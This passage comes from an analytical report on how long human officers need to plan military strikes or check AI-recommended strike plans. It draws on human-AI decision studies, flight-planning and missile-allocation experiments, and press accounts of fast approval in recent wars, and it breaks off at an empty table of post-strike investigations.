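A critic could also help without anyone having to repair a plan. Suppose a crew draws up three options, each with a 48 percent chance of being viable. If their faults were independent, at least one would be viable about 86 percent of the time, and the critic would mainly need to rule out the others. But a crew that has the missile's range wrong will probably repeat the error in all three, so the true chance is lower.

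It is hard to judge how well the 48 percent figure applies to real targeting cells. Experienced planners using their own systems on a routine strike should do better, leaving a critic fewer errors to catch. But wars bring in people who are new to the job, as the expansion of the air operations centre did in 2003.

Supporters of recommending aids can reply that if software can produce plans that are 97 percent viable, there is little sense in having people write bad ones for it to correct. This argument is strong for problems like those in DASH-3, with clean data and an unfamiliar mix of forces, but weaker when the data are wrong, as with the unlisted clinic near the launcher.

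## The added time when a person must answer first

In the DASH trials, nobody had to commit to a plan before the software showed its own, so the results cannot show how much time planning first adds. Researchers in other fields have timed people who had to answer first on smaller tasks, such as logic puzzles and reading X-rays. Most of them used software that recommended an answer either at once or only after the person had given one. Their experiments can measure the time added by answering first, but not the time it takes to read a critic's list of faults, because the software offered answers instead of criticism.

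### Puzzles about sick aliens

The experiments in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) bear most directly on the problem, since they varied both whether the person or the AI answered first and how hurried people were. Online participants prescribed medicines to a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. In one puzzle, tranquillisers suited an alien with thirst, bloating, migraine and low blood pressure. The list did not mention low blood pressure, so people had to infer it from another rule, under which brain fog causes low blood pressure.

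People chose among five medicines. Two could be correct, but one of them accounted for more of the symptoms. That one earned a full point, the other earned half a point, and a wrong choice earned nothing.

The aid named a medicine and gave a one-line reason. The researchers set it in advance to name the best medicine on 60 percent of puzzles, the second-best on 20 percent and a wrong one on 20 percent, for an average score of 0.70. It was always right on the first two puzzles, because earlier research had found that early errors can bias people against the software.

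Some people worked without the aid. Some saw its answer together with the puzzle (*aid first*). Others gave their own answer, then saw the aid's and could change theirs (*answer first*). A last group got a random mixture of all three. To hurry people, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One counted down the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red when it ran out, but nobody had to stop.

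In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the timers. With the timers, people took 41 seconds per puzzle when they saw the aid first and 55 seconds when they answered first. Their accuracy was 0.74 and 0.76, which was not a reliable difference. Overreliance, here the share of the aid's faulty answers that people gave as their own, was 0.59 with the aid first and 0.44 when people answered first. Without the timers, people took 76 seconds with the aid first and 79 when they answered first, and neither time nor overreliance differed reliably.

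Taken alone, these numbers are unfavorable to planning first. The rule seems to add a third to the time people take when time is short and nothing when they have plenty, but four other comparisons in the paper make the second result doubtful.

| Who took part | Timers | Aid first (seconds) | Answer first (seconds) | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 people who alternated between working with and without timers | no | 48 | 65 | 17 |
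| The same 159 people | yes | 39 | 56 | 17 |
| 316 people, separate groups for each design | no | 76 | 79 | 3 |
| 316 people, separate groups for each design | yes | 41 | 55 | 14 |
| 316 people, the group that got a mixture | no | 60 | 95 | 35 |
| 316 people, the group that got a mixture | yes | 43 | 66 | 23 |

Answering first took reliably longer in five of the six rows. The exception is the 3-second gap, which the experiment with 159 people may explain. Participants alternated between five-minute spells with and without timers, and once they had worked against the clock, they stayed fast after the timers had gone. Targeting crews also train against the clock, so they may well work like the hurried participants even on a quiet day. If so, answering first would take them longer on quiet days too.

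The 35-second gap, by contrast, is probably too large. People who get a recommendation only some of the time rely on it more when they get it, and Swaroop and colleagues found this effect in the mixed group when there were no timers. This heavier reliance would have made the aid-first puzzles unusually quick. For people under time pressure, an increase in time of a third to a half fits all three rows with timers.

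The timers may have added to that. The recommended time was 80 seconds for people who answered first (60 for their own answer and 20 to reconsider) and 60 seconds for people who saw the aid first. A stricter test would have given both groups the same total.

### What the extra seconds bought

Suppose two people each do 100 of these puzzles under time pressure, and the aid's answer is faulty on about 40 of them. At the measured rates, the person who sees the aid first copies about 24 of the faulty answers, and the person who answers first copies about 18. Answering first takes 23 minutes longer over the whole set, or nearly four minutes for each copied error it prevents. A targeting cell would readily accept that delay to avoid hitting a clinic, but less readily to replace an adequate jet with a slightly better one.

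Even this makes the rule look slightly better than it is. A person who rejects a faulty answer can still pick a wrong one, and half of the aid's faulty answers were second-best medicines that earned half a point. This is partly why accuracy rose by only 0.02 when overreliance fell sizeably.

Answering first improved accuracy more for people who often copied the aid's faulty answers. The researchers split participants into halves by how often they did this. In the mixed group, the heavier copiers working under time pressure on hard puzzles were 55 percent accurate when they saw the aid first and 70 percent accurate when they answered first. On easy puzzles, the same people were equally accurate either way, and faster with the aid first. Answering first did not reliably improve the lighter copiers' accuracy on either kind of puzzle.

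The evidence for this large 15-point jump is thin. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the group had about 46 people, of whom about two dozen were heavier copiers. The researchers also seem to have sorted people by how often they copied errors and then scored them on the same 20 minutes of work. People selected for copying errors will tend to score badly wherever copying is easiest.

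The drop in overreliance is better supported. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient richest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated aid identified the ingredient correctly about three times in four. Three of the designs were meant to force people to think: one made them answer first, one made them wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, and one showed it only if they clicked for it. Taken together, they cut the share of the aid's wrong identifications that people accepted from 0.64 to 0.48. On the meals the aid got wrong, people using these designs still did worse than people with no aid.

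Buçinca and colleagues did not list response time among their measures, so the experiment shows the benefit but not the added time. People may not need to commit to an answer to get the benefit. The three designs did not differ reliably from one another, and people who only had to wait may have used the 30 seconds to form a view. The groups were too small to show that waiting works as well as answering. If it does, officers who study the map while the software is still working get some of the protection with no added time.

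### Why the penalty varies

The cost of answering first depends on three quantities:

- Penalty = time to make one's own answer + time to read the aid's answer afterwards − time to review the aid's answer when it comes first

If reviewing a recommendation means solving most of the problem anyway, requiring a person to answer first adds little time. If people can judge a recommendation much faster than they can produce one, the requirement adds nearly all the time it takes to produce one.

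The alien puzzles belong to the first kind. Under time pressure, people with no aid took 44 seconds per puzzle, only 3 more than people who saw the aid's answer straight away, presumably because checking a medicine against the rules takes about as long as finding one. The aid did raise accuracy, from 0.51 to 0.74. People who answered first took 55 seconds, which is the 44 seconds of unaided work plus 11 to look at the aid's answer and decide whether to switch.

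Software that radiologists use as a *second reader* adds time in the same way. The radiologist reads the whole scan alone, then looks at the spots the software has marked. This must take longer than the reading alone, unless radiologists hurry their own reading because they know the software will follow.

People may have hurried in this way in the puzzles. Without timers, people with no aid took 86 seconds, and people who answered first took 79 seconds for both steps together. The gap may be chance, since the standard error on the 86 seconds is 12 seconds, but people who expect a second chance may also put less effort into their first answer. If officers did this with a critic, planning first would add less time but also protect them less.

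How much time people can save by reviewing a plan depends on the question they ask about it. Swaroop and colleagues included second-best medicines because people can easily confirm that such a medicine is correct and may stop there without looking for the better one. Similarly, an officer reviewing a strike on the launcher can quickly check fuel and weapons or take longer to compare approaches. Planning first adds more time for cells that only ask whether a plan is viable than for cells that ask whether it is the best available, because the latter would do much of the planning work anyway.

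### Radiologists who hardly changed their minds

The best-known result showing that answering first adds no time comes from specialists doing their own job. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to judge which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the software's judgements from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis, then clicked a button to reveal the software's and could revise. The researchers expected the extra step to slow people down substantially, but the two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per X-ray.

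The study was much too small to settle the matter. The fastest radiologist averaged a little over a minute per image and the slowest more than six, so chance differences between the two groups could outweigh any effect of the design. Based on the standard errors that Fogliato and colleagues report, the difference between the averages is uncertain by more than a minute in either direction. Their data are compatible with a one-third increase in time, or about a minute on a three-minute task. They acknowledge that the spread in times calls for a larger sample.

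For critiquing aids, how the radiologists used the second step matters more than how long it took. Those who answered first changed 70 of their 10,560 judgements. When the software disagreed with them, they deferred to it only about 5 percent of the time, although it was more accurate overall (94 percent against about 90). A quick second step may therefore mean that people barely reconsidered their answers, just as an officer who clicked past a critic's list of faults would finish quickly.

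The researchers suggest that the radiologists who saw the software's view first may also have weighed it more carefully, which would have used up whatever time they saved. These radiologists wanted a colleague's opinion more often when they disagreed with the software, which fits that explanation. They also agreed with the software more often than those who answered first, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where experts seldom disagree, they were right 62 percent of the time when the software was wrong, compared with 66 percent for those who answered first. When the software was right, the figures were 96 and 94 percent.

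Answering first made almost no difference when the software flagged a finding that needed immediate medical care. People agreed with the flag in 67 percent of judgements if they saw it from the start and 65 percent if they answered first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. The radiologists seem to have thought for themselves when the animal's life was at stake. If officers do the same when a plan comes near a protected building, answering first would add less protection in the cases that matter most. But officers who handle several hundred strikes a day may find it harder to stay as careful as a radiologist reading 20 images in a sitting.

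At the end, the radiologists who had seen the software first were more likely to feel that it had sped them up. The measured times did not support this, which is a reason to be cautious about battle managers' impressions of their own tools.

Reopening finished work takes extra time. Fogliato and colleagues liken it to recovering from an interruption, because people have to recall the case before they can reconsider it. They also cite research showing that people find decisions hard to reverse once they have put effort into them. A radiologist reopens a case alone and a moment after closing it, but in a targeting cell, the officer who cleared the airspace may already be working on the next launcher when the critic reports a fault. How long that officer needs to recall the case depends largely on how fast the critic answers, since nobody has time to move on during a two-second check.

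### Where the hurry falls

Planning first divides the work into two stages, and a short window can reduce the time for either. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer first, and separately limited the time before the first answer and the time for the final decision. Less time before the first answer had no consistent effect across types of task on how much people relied on the software. Less time for the final decision usually made people rely on it less, and they mostly kept their first answer.

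The launcher allows 15 minutes for planning, and a cell will tend to plan until the last moment and give the critic whatever time is left. Going by the results of Cao and colleagues, officers who get the criticism with a minute to go will probably keep their plan, so the critique will have taken time and changed nothing. If the window is too short for both stages, skipping the critique may be better than rushing it.

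Not every study finds that hurried people fall back on their own answers. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology study, found that reliance on the software's advice averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the software. The difference is modest, and in that comparison the pressure applied to the whole assessment rather than one stage of it.

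In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw the software's verdict, and then confirmed or changed their answer. In one part of the experiment, people had to finish within 30 seconds to earn a bonus. When ChatGPT had written an explanation for the software's verdict, the time limit made people worse both at adopting good advice and at resisting bad advice. The effects were weaker without an explanation.

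The limit also made people hurry more than they needed to. Without it they took about 30 seconds per review, but with a 30-second limit they took 20. The researchers attribute the poorer decisions to this rushing. Everybody in the experiment answered first, so it doesn't measure how much time answering first adds. The result does suggest that a countdown in a targeting cell could lead officers to use less time than the launcher would have allowed.

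### Software that checks students' plans

A critiquing aid could also shorten planning by catching mistakes early. People who plan unaided build on their mistakes, and the later they notice them, the more they have to redo. One experiment at Arizona State University tested such an aid on a real planning task.

In *iPass*, Grover, Sengupta and colleagues had students draw up a plan of study for a graduate degree. The plan had to follow rules such as totalling 30 credits, including the required courses, putting prerequisites in the right order and naming a committee chair from the student's own specialism. The software had two tools. A *validator* checked a complete or partial plan and reported which rule it broke. A *suggester* completed a partial plan and explained its choices if asked.

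*RADAR*, a poster by Grover, Sengupta and colleagues on the same experiment, describes 56 students in four groups of 14. One group had no support, one had the validator, one had the suggester and one had both. Each student made two plans, with 20 minutes for each. The students without support still had to pass a correctness check before submitting, so the experiment compares a critic that explains faults with a check that only blocks invalid plans.

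On both plans, students with both the validator and the suggester finished reliably faster than students without either, but neither tool alone reliably saved time. The experiment therefore supports only indirectly the idea that a critic saves time, and it gives no reason to rank a critic above or below a recommending aid on speed.

Some evidence favours the validator. The groups that had it sped up most between their first and second plans, though for the group with only the validator, chance could produce such a result up to one time in ten. The researchers think students learned the rules from the error messages. The experiment may also have hidden part of the saving. With 14 students in a group, only a large difference would show up reliably. Many students without support never managed a valid plan, and the 20-minute limit presumably cut short some of the slowest attempts. The recorded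 times also included filling in a feedback form.

Only this experiment had a task about as long as planning a strike in DASH-3, which took people around 19 minutes. Its students also forgot prerequisites, much as the battle managers forgot parts of their briefing. For the launcher, a validator that caught a wrong missile range in the third minute would spare the cell from arranging refuelling for jets that could never make the shot.

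But the students ran the validator on half-finished plans, whenever they liked. A cell that submits only complete plans would learn of the wrong missile range after it had arranged the refuelling, and would lose most of the time saving. The students were also only slightly quicker than when planning unaided, and they still made their plans by hand, which a cell with a recommending aid does not do.

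### How far the puzzles carry over to strike plans

The 14-second penalty can be extrapolated to a strike plan in two simple ways, though no evidence supports either. If the penalty is a fixed amount of time, it takes up less than 2 percent of the launcher's 15 minutes, which is negligible. If it is a fixed proportion, a cell that needed 10 minutes to review and decide on a recommended plan would need 13 to 15 minutes if it had to make its own plan first.

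Both probably underestimate the added time, because making and reviewing an answer took similar times in the puzzles. Working alone took 44 seconds and reviewing the aid's answer took 41. Strike plans have more parts than a choice among five medicines, and putting the parts together may take far longer than checking them. The 19 minutes in DASH-3 were all spent making options. Planning first would add little if reviewing the software's plan took 15 minutes, but about a quarter of an hour per target if reviewing took 3.

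Other differences between the puzzles and targeting affect the benefit of answering first more than the time it takes. The puzzle-solvers had everything they needed on the screen, so the experiment could not test whether people who think first are more likely to notice an ambulance that is missing from the software's data. Swaroop and colleagues point out that unfamiliar puzzles may make people think carefully whichever design they use, which would hide some of the benefit of answering first. Officers on their fortieth routine strike of the week are more likely to act from habit, so the rule may prevent more errors for them than it did in the puzzles. On the other hand, officers have training and colleagues, and because they are accountable for the result, they have much more reason to be careful than volunteers competing for a three-dollar bonus.

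The volunteers could also always finish after the timer turned red, and the researchers recorded the longer time. The puzzles had no penalty for late answers, whereas officers cannot exceed the launcher's 15-minute limit.

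## The time spent checking and correcting recommendations

When an aid recommends a plan, officers don't have to make one, but they still have to judge it. The time added by having officers plan first depends largely on how long a proper review takes, and few military trials have timed one. The CADET experiment did, but its 20-minute figure includes editing as well as reviewing.

### From the screen to approval

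Suppose the aid proposes striking the launcher with two jets approaching from the north, each carrying one guided bomb. An officer starts by reading the plan. Reading is quick and catches faults that are visible in the plan itself, such as jets that would arrive after the launcher is expected to leave.

Then the officer checks the plan against information from outside the aid, such as the drone video, the latest weather or a call to the nearest ground unit. This usually takes longer because someone has to find the information and other people have to respond. If the ground unit takes four minutes to reply, that uses more than a quarter of the launcher's 15 minutes. This step is also the easiest to skip, because an approved plan looks the same whether or not anyone made the call.

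If the officer finds a fault, the cell can repair the plan or replace it. Moving the approach from north to east might take two minutes. Changing the aircraft takes longer, because the fuel, the timing and the airspace clearance all depend on that choice. The software can produce a new plan in seconds, but officers then have to review it. If three plans in ten are faulty, the faults are independent, and officers catch every fault, they will review about 1.4 plans on average to reach one they can accept. Faults often aren't independent, though. If the software's weather data are out of date, the second plan will probably repeat the mistake in the first.

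For a recommending aid, then, the human time per plan before approval is roughly:

- Time per plan = review time + (share of plans in which officers find a fault × correction time)

The formula counts only the faults that officers find, because a missed fault takes no time to correct. This makes careless review look fast. The table compares two invented cells that each receive 100 recommended plans, 30 of them faulty, and take 8 minutes per repair.

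| | Careful cell | Hurried cell |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per plan | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Faults found | 24 | 6 |
| Total review time | 500 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Total correction time | 192 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Total time | 692 minutes | 148 minutes |
| Faulty plans approved | 6 | 24 |

The hurried cell finishes nearly five times as fast, but about a quarter of the time it saves comes from not repairing faults that its officers never noticed.

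### Why subtle faults cost the most

An officer who sees a blatant fault, such as a missing refuelling aircraft, rejects the plan within half a minute and has nearly all of the window left for another. The example of a subtle fault from DASH-2 was a plan built around a sensor that did not suit the weather. Nothing about that plan looks odd. To find the fault, the officer has to know the weather, know the sensor and think of comparing the two.

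Officers tend to find subtle faults late, when there is less time to repair them. If they have 15 minutes for planning and a repair takes 8 minutes, an officer who finds a fault in the second minute has a corrected plan by the tenth, but one who finds it in the ninth has a corrected plan only in the seventeenth, after the launcher has gone.

Subtle faults also lengthen the review of sound plans, because officers can't tell in advance which plans have them and must make the same comparisons every time. The best tool in DASH-3 produced viable plans 97 percent of the time. An officer who spent five minutes on each of that tool's plans would review for nearly three hours, on average, to find one bad one. That would be hard to keep up for weeks, or to defend to a commander who wants more strikes, when cutting each review to one minute would do no visible harm on 97 plans out of 100.

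A quick review can still be careful. An officer who knows the road well, or whose screen shows the weather beside the sensor's limits, can check in seconds what would otherwise take minutes. Without such help, a proper check can take almost as long as planning, as it did in the alien puzzles. Review time alone therefore doesn't show whether a fast officer checked the recommendation or has stopped looking.

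The best recent measurements of review as the slow step come from programming, where people now have to judge a lot of AI-written code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers in projects they knew well. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. They accepted less than 44 percent of the code the tools offered, so they spent much of their reading time on code they rejected. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, said in early 2026 that newer tools probably do speed such programmers up. Faster writing can still lengthen the queue for review. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025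 that teams using AI heavily merged 98 percent more changes, while the time changes spent in review rose by 91 percent.

### Recommendations that were sometimes wrong

Researchers can tell careful review from careless review only if they know which recommendations were wrong. Crocoll and Coury ran an early military experiment of this kind in 1990, summarised in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007). People had to identify and engage targets in an air-defence task using an aid that made mistakes. The aid gave either status information about a target or a recommendation about what the target was. Its mistakes harmed performance more when they came as recommendations.

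Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) extended the comparison in a more realistic simulation, which Parasuraman and colleagues describe in more detail. Participants saw a map of a battlefield with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Four kinds of aid offered help:

- a list of possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distances between them, but no ranking
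- a ranked list of all the pairings
- the three best pairings
- the single best pairing

Three of the four aids made recommendations, while the fourth supplied information and left pairings unranked. The researchers set the aid to be right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

When the aid was right, all the versions made people's choices more accurate. The recommending versions helped more than the unranked list, and the single best pairing helped the most. People also chose faster with reliable recommendations. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell steeply with all three recommending versions, but not with the unranked list.

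In this experiment, offering three options, or even a ranking of everything, did not protect people from a bad ranking, though designers might hope that comparing options would keep officers thinking. This matters for the tools in the DASH trials, which ranked their many options. Parasuraman and colleagues think the unranked list was safer because people still had to weigh the options themselves, with the raw facts in view. They add that people who receive recommendations may stop looking for options the aid has left out.

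The time saved and the accuracy lost may well have the same cause. Someone who no longer compares the pairings will choose sooner but also choose wrongly whenever the aid does. The 80 percent aid was right on four decisions out of five, though, and on those a recommendation was better than a plain list. Whether the time saved justifies the accuracy lost depends on how much worse a wrong engagement is than a slow one, which the simulation could not determine.

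Wrong advice did more damage with the 80 percent aid than with the 60 percent aid. People who seldom see an aid fail get used to following it. Better software therefore makes fewer errors, but people find each one harder to catch. Officers may still approve fewer bad plans with the better software. If it errs on 3 plans in 100 and they miss all 3, they approve 3 bad plans, compared with 6 if it errs on 30 and they catch 24.

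People can also rely too much on a poor aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites research on diagnostic aids suggesting that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below about 75 percent, even when they would do better to ignore it. People's dependence can change with how obvious the aid's errors are. One company's tool in DASH-2 gave valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time, which is below that threshold. But the crews in DASH-3 produced viable options only 48 percent of the time. If crews did no better on the DASH-2 task, following the tool would still have improved their results.

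### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested a task more like making a strike plan, which is a bigger decision than choosing a pairing. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute a flight around storms while balancing fuel, time and safety. Ten pilots used each of three system designs.

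Some pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and good altitudes. Others could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set, such as no more than light turbulence. The remaining ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route before they had done anything. The sketching design is close to planning first with a simple critic, since the computer reported the consequences of routes the pilots proposed.

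In one case, the computer suggested a reasonable route that passed fairly close to a storm. In another, it suggested a poor route because it treated the weather forecast as certain. That route ran between two severe Texas thunderstorms that might have grown together. The table shows how many of the ten pilots using each design did what each column describes.

| Design | Ordinary storm: took the computer's route | Ordinary storm: worked out more than one route | Texas storms: took the poor route | Texas storms: worked out different directions |
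|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Suggestion on request | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic suggestion | 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

With the ordinary storm, pilots hardly looked for other routes once the computer had suggested one. Six of the ten pilots who sketched chose a more cautious route farther north, and their spoken comments showed that they were considering that the forecast might be wrong. Layton and colleagues attribute this to sketching, which made the pilots choose the flight path one leg at a time and so zoom in on the point where the direct leg passed close to the storm. Most of the others looked at the suggested route on a map of the whole country and concluded that it was fine. An officer who reviews a strike plan on a summary screen also sees it without the close detail.

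The pilots' choices in the Texas storms are harder to explain by laziness. Of the ten pilots who saw the poor suggestion straight away, nine also worked out a route in a different direction, more than in either other group, but four of the ten still chose the poor route. Several of these pilots rejected the western alternative because they found moderate turbulence on part of it, then went back to the computer's route without examining that one as strictly. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. A targeting cell short of time would probably also fall back on the computer's suggestion when it found a fault in an alternative, and could honestly report that it had considered another option.

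The evidence on the poor route is weak, because with ten pilots per group, a gap as wide as the one between 1 and 4 would turn up by chance about three times in ten. The change in how widely pilots searched in the ordinary case is much better supported. The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights with the pilots. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports that second study and aims to identify when a computer's suggestions help dispatchers and when they harm them.

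Pilots who sketched also made mistakes that the computer would have prevented. In another case, four of the ten flew south of a storm, using about 3 percent more fuel and taking 8 minutes longer. Three pilots in the group never looked at the winds. For the Texas storms, one pilot planned a detour that burned 24 percent more fuel than the sensible route. Layton and colleagues warn that searching for a good route by hand could also use up valuable time in an emergency. They did not report how long the pilots took, so we can't tell from the experiment which design was quickest.

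The designers had predicted that early suggestions would make people think less about uncertainty, but they did not realize that this applied to the ordinary storm until they saw the sketching pilots avoid it. Anyone who writes rules for a critic would have the same difficulty recognizing which cases a prediction applies to.

### Replanning missile strikes in 90 seconds

One experiment on strike planning came close to measuring how long a correction takes. *Effects of Time Pressure*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, from M. L. Cummings's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports an experiment in which people matched Tomahawk cruise missiles on several ships to missions planned in advance. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment. Within those limits, planners were to cover the most important missions first, use missiles likely to hit, and prefer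 ships due back in port soon. They could press a button to get an automatic solution, which always met the warhead and navigation requirements but usually wasn't the best available.

Each planner had five minutes per scenario. In one scenario the orders stayed the same. In the other, a message after three and a half minutes reversed the priorities of the missions, leaving planners 90 seconds to rebuild the plan. The researchers analysed data from 16 people, mostly students.

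Participants had about twice the odds of using the automation more often under the tighter deadline (plausible range 1.2 to 3.4 times). Overall performance did not differ reliably between the scenarios. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the time pressure may have been too mild to matter, or that the extra use of automation may have made up for it. With 16 participants, a moderate drop in performance could also have gone undetected.

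The participant who did best under pressure trusted the algorithm, calling up the automatic solution after the new orders arrived and changing the assignment of one pair of missiles. Advocates of recommending aids have this process in mind, in which the aid produces a plan in seconds and a person makes a small correction. Several other participants said later that they should have used the automation after the new orders but had been too hurried to think of it. Those who insisted on planning by hand seemed to the researchers to suffer most from the new orders, though the study did not measure this.

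The experiment tests repair well but review poorly, because the message told everybody exactly what had changed and nobody had to discover a fault. The automatic solution also never broke a fixed rule, so a planner who accepted it without checking could get a mediocre plan but not a forbidden one. A participant from the US Air Force, used to computer-aided flight planning, took the automatic solution as "good enough" and adjusted it only a little. This was sensible because the software could not make a serious mistake, but the tools in the DASH trials could, as could any aid using an out-of-date list of protected places.

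### Review times reported from recent wars

The shortest published review times come from Gaza. In *Lavender* (2024), a report for the Israeli magazine +972, Yuval Abraham quoted unnamed intelligence officers on a system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

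The Israeli military denied the central claim. In a statement the Guardian published, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who it said must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own orders. The two accounts of how the officers worked contradict each other, and outsiders have no records of individual approvals to show which is right.

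If the officers' figures are accurate, one person could clear 180 names an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman marked in error, but not a man the system had confused with another man. In this account, the review was fast because officers checked only the target's sex, although most of the likely errors concerned other facts.

The American evidence is thinner. GZERO Media relays Katrina Manson's reporting on an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little information about why the software had flagged them. This is one man's account and gives no times, but it fits Rovira and colleagues' finding that people follow an aid more readily once it has usually been right. It also suggests that an officer who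 can't see the reasons for a recommendation has to reconstruct them before checking them, which may take as long as starting from nothing.

Both accounts concern decisions about whether something or somebody is a target, not whether a finished strike plan is sound. A plan has more parts to check, so 20 seconds would allow even less of a real review. By contrast, the Army corps that used software on a sensitive target in an exercise reported completing its approval and review within two hours. Public counts of targets struck in the 2026 Iran campaign do not show how long anyone spent on each.

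A high tempo leaves the least time for review when one person must approve every plan. The cell of 20 planners with 300 plans to produce had 48 minutes of staff time for each, which is enough for a careful check. A single senior officer who has to approve all 300 in a 12-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Staff can prepare the decision, but then the officer is judging their check rather than the plan. Commanders can shorten the queue by letting more officers approve strikes, but some of them would be less senior than the approval rule intended.

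### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives heard testimony on whether people can check machine recommendations at this speed (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had cut decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", and doubted that a person supervising several systems at once could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before harm occurs. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that the shorter decision times make it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone used real judgement before a strike.

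The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, none from the Pentagon, which has stated its position elsewhere. A 2023 directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it sets no minimum time for that judgement. The military maintains that commanders always make the final call. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy listed fast "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, among its intended results, and its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around current AI.

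The Pentagon can fairly reply that a fixed minimum review time would make little sense, since a missile launcher about to fire and an empty warehouse don't need the same review. Without one, though, its own standard that a human makes the final call is hard to test, because an officer who decides in 20 seconds meets it just as one who takes 20 minutes does.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, notes that small changes in the input of a statistical AI system can produce substantially different output. If officers correct one detail and run such a system again, the new plan may differ from the old one in many places. They then have to spend time reviewing more than the detail they changed, whereas after repairing a plan by hand they could check that detail alone.

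Although AI can shorten the time available for checking, one witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that it can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. For example, software could compare this week's picture of a farmhouse with last month's in seconds, a check that takes an officer many minutes, but only if someone asked for the comparison.

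The commission opened the hearing with a case in which a review took only moments and worked. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, army squad leader Nick Ellison came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were shooting to celebrate their brother's wedding. Ellison could decide quickly because he could see what he needed to know. Officers at a distant headquarters have to ask someone for that information and wait for the answer.

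Mysyshyn wanted tests of military AI to include realistic time pressure and to show whether operators can interrupt a system. Finding out how long officers take to check a recommendation in practice would also require measurements after the software enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of ten officials, each building a military AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage continuous monitoring, but three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects after deployment.

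## Errors discovered only after a strike

A targeting cell can take back a bad plan only until the jets release their bombs, whereas a programmer who merges faulty code can usually restore the old version in a few minutes. If an officer notices before the release that the farmhouse near the launcher has become a clinic, the cell spends some minutes replanning and may lose its chance to hit the launcher. If the officer learns it only from the drone video of the explosion, the cell cannot undo the harm to the people inside.

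A strike on the wrong people can look like a success for a long time, whereas faulty code tends to get noticed because something stops working and users complain. On 1 April 2018 a US strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in central Somalia. As The Intercept (2019) reported, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later AFRICOM admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead.

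### The time a missed fault takes afterwards

Some undetected faults lead to a repeat strike, as when a bomb misses because planners chose a sensor that did not suit the weather. A bridge will still be there for a second attempt, but a launcher crew that has heard one bomb will probably leave, so the cell has to find the truck again. Public totals of targets struck do not separate second attempts from first ones, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

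Investigations take much longer. The table covers four strikes. The Barisha case comes from *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars by Shabibi (2026), and the Jamaame case from UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. For Minab, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says the report had been nearly complete for months, and Banner and Backbone's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate* said in late November that it was still unreleased.

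| Strike | What US forces concluded | Time taken | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
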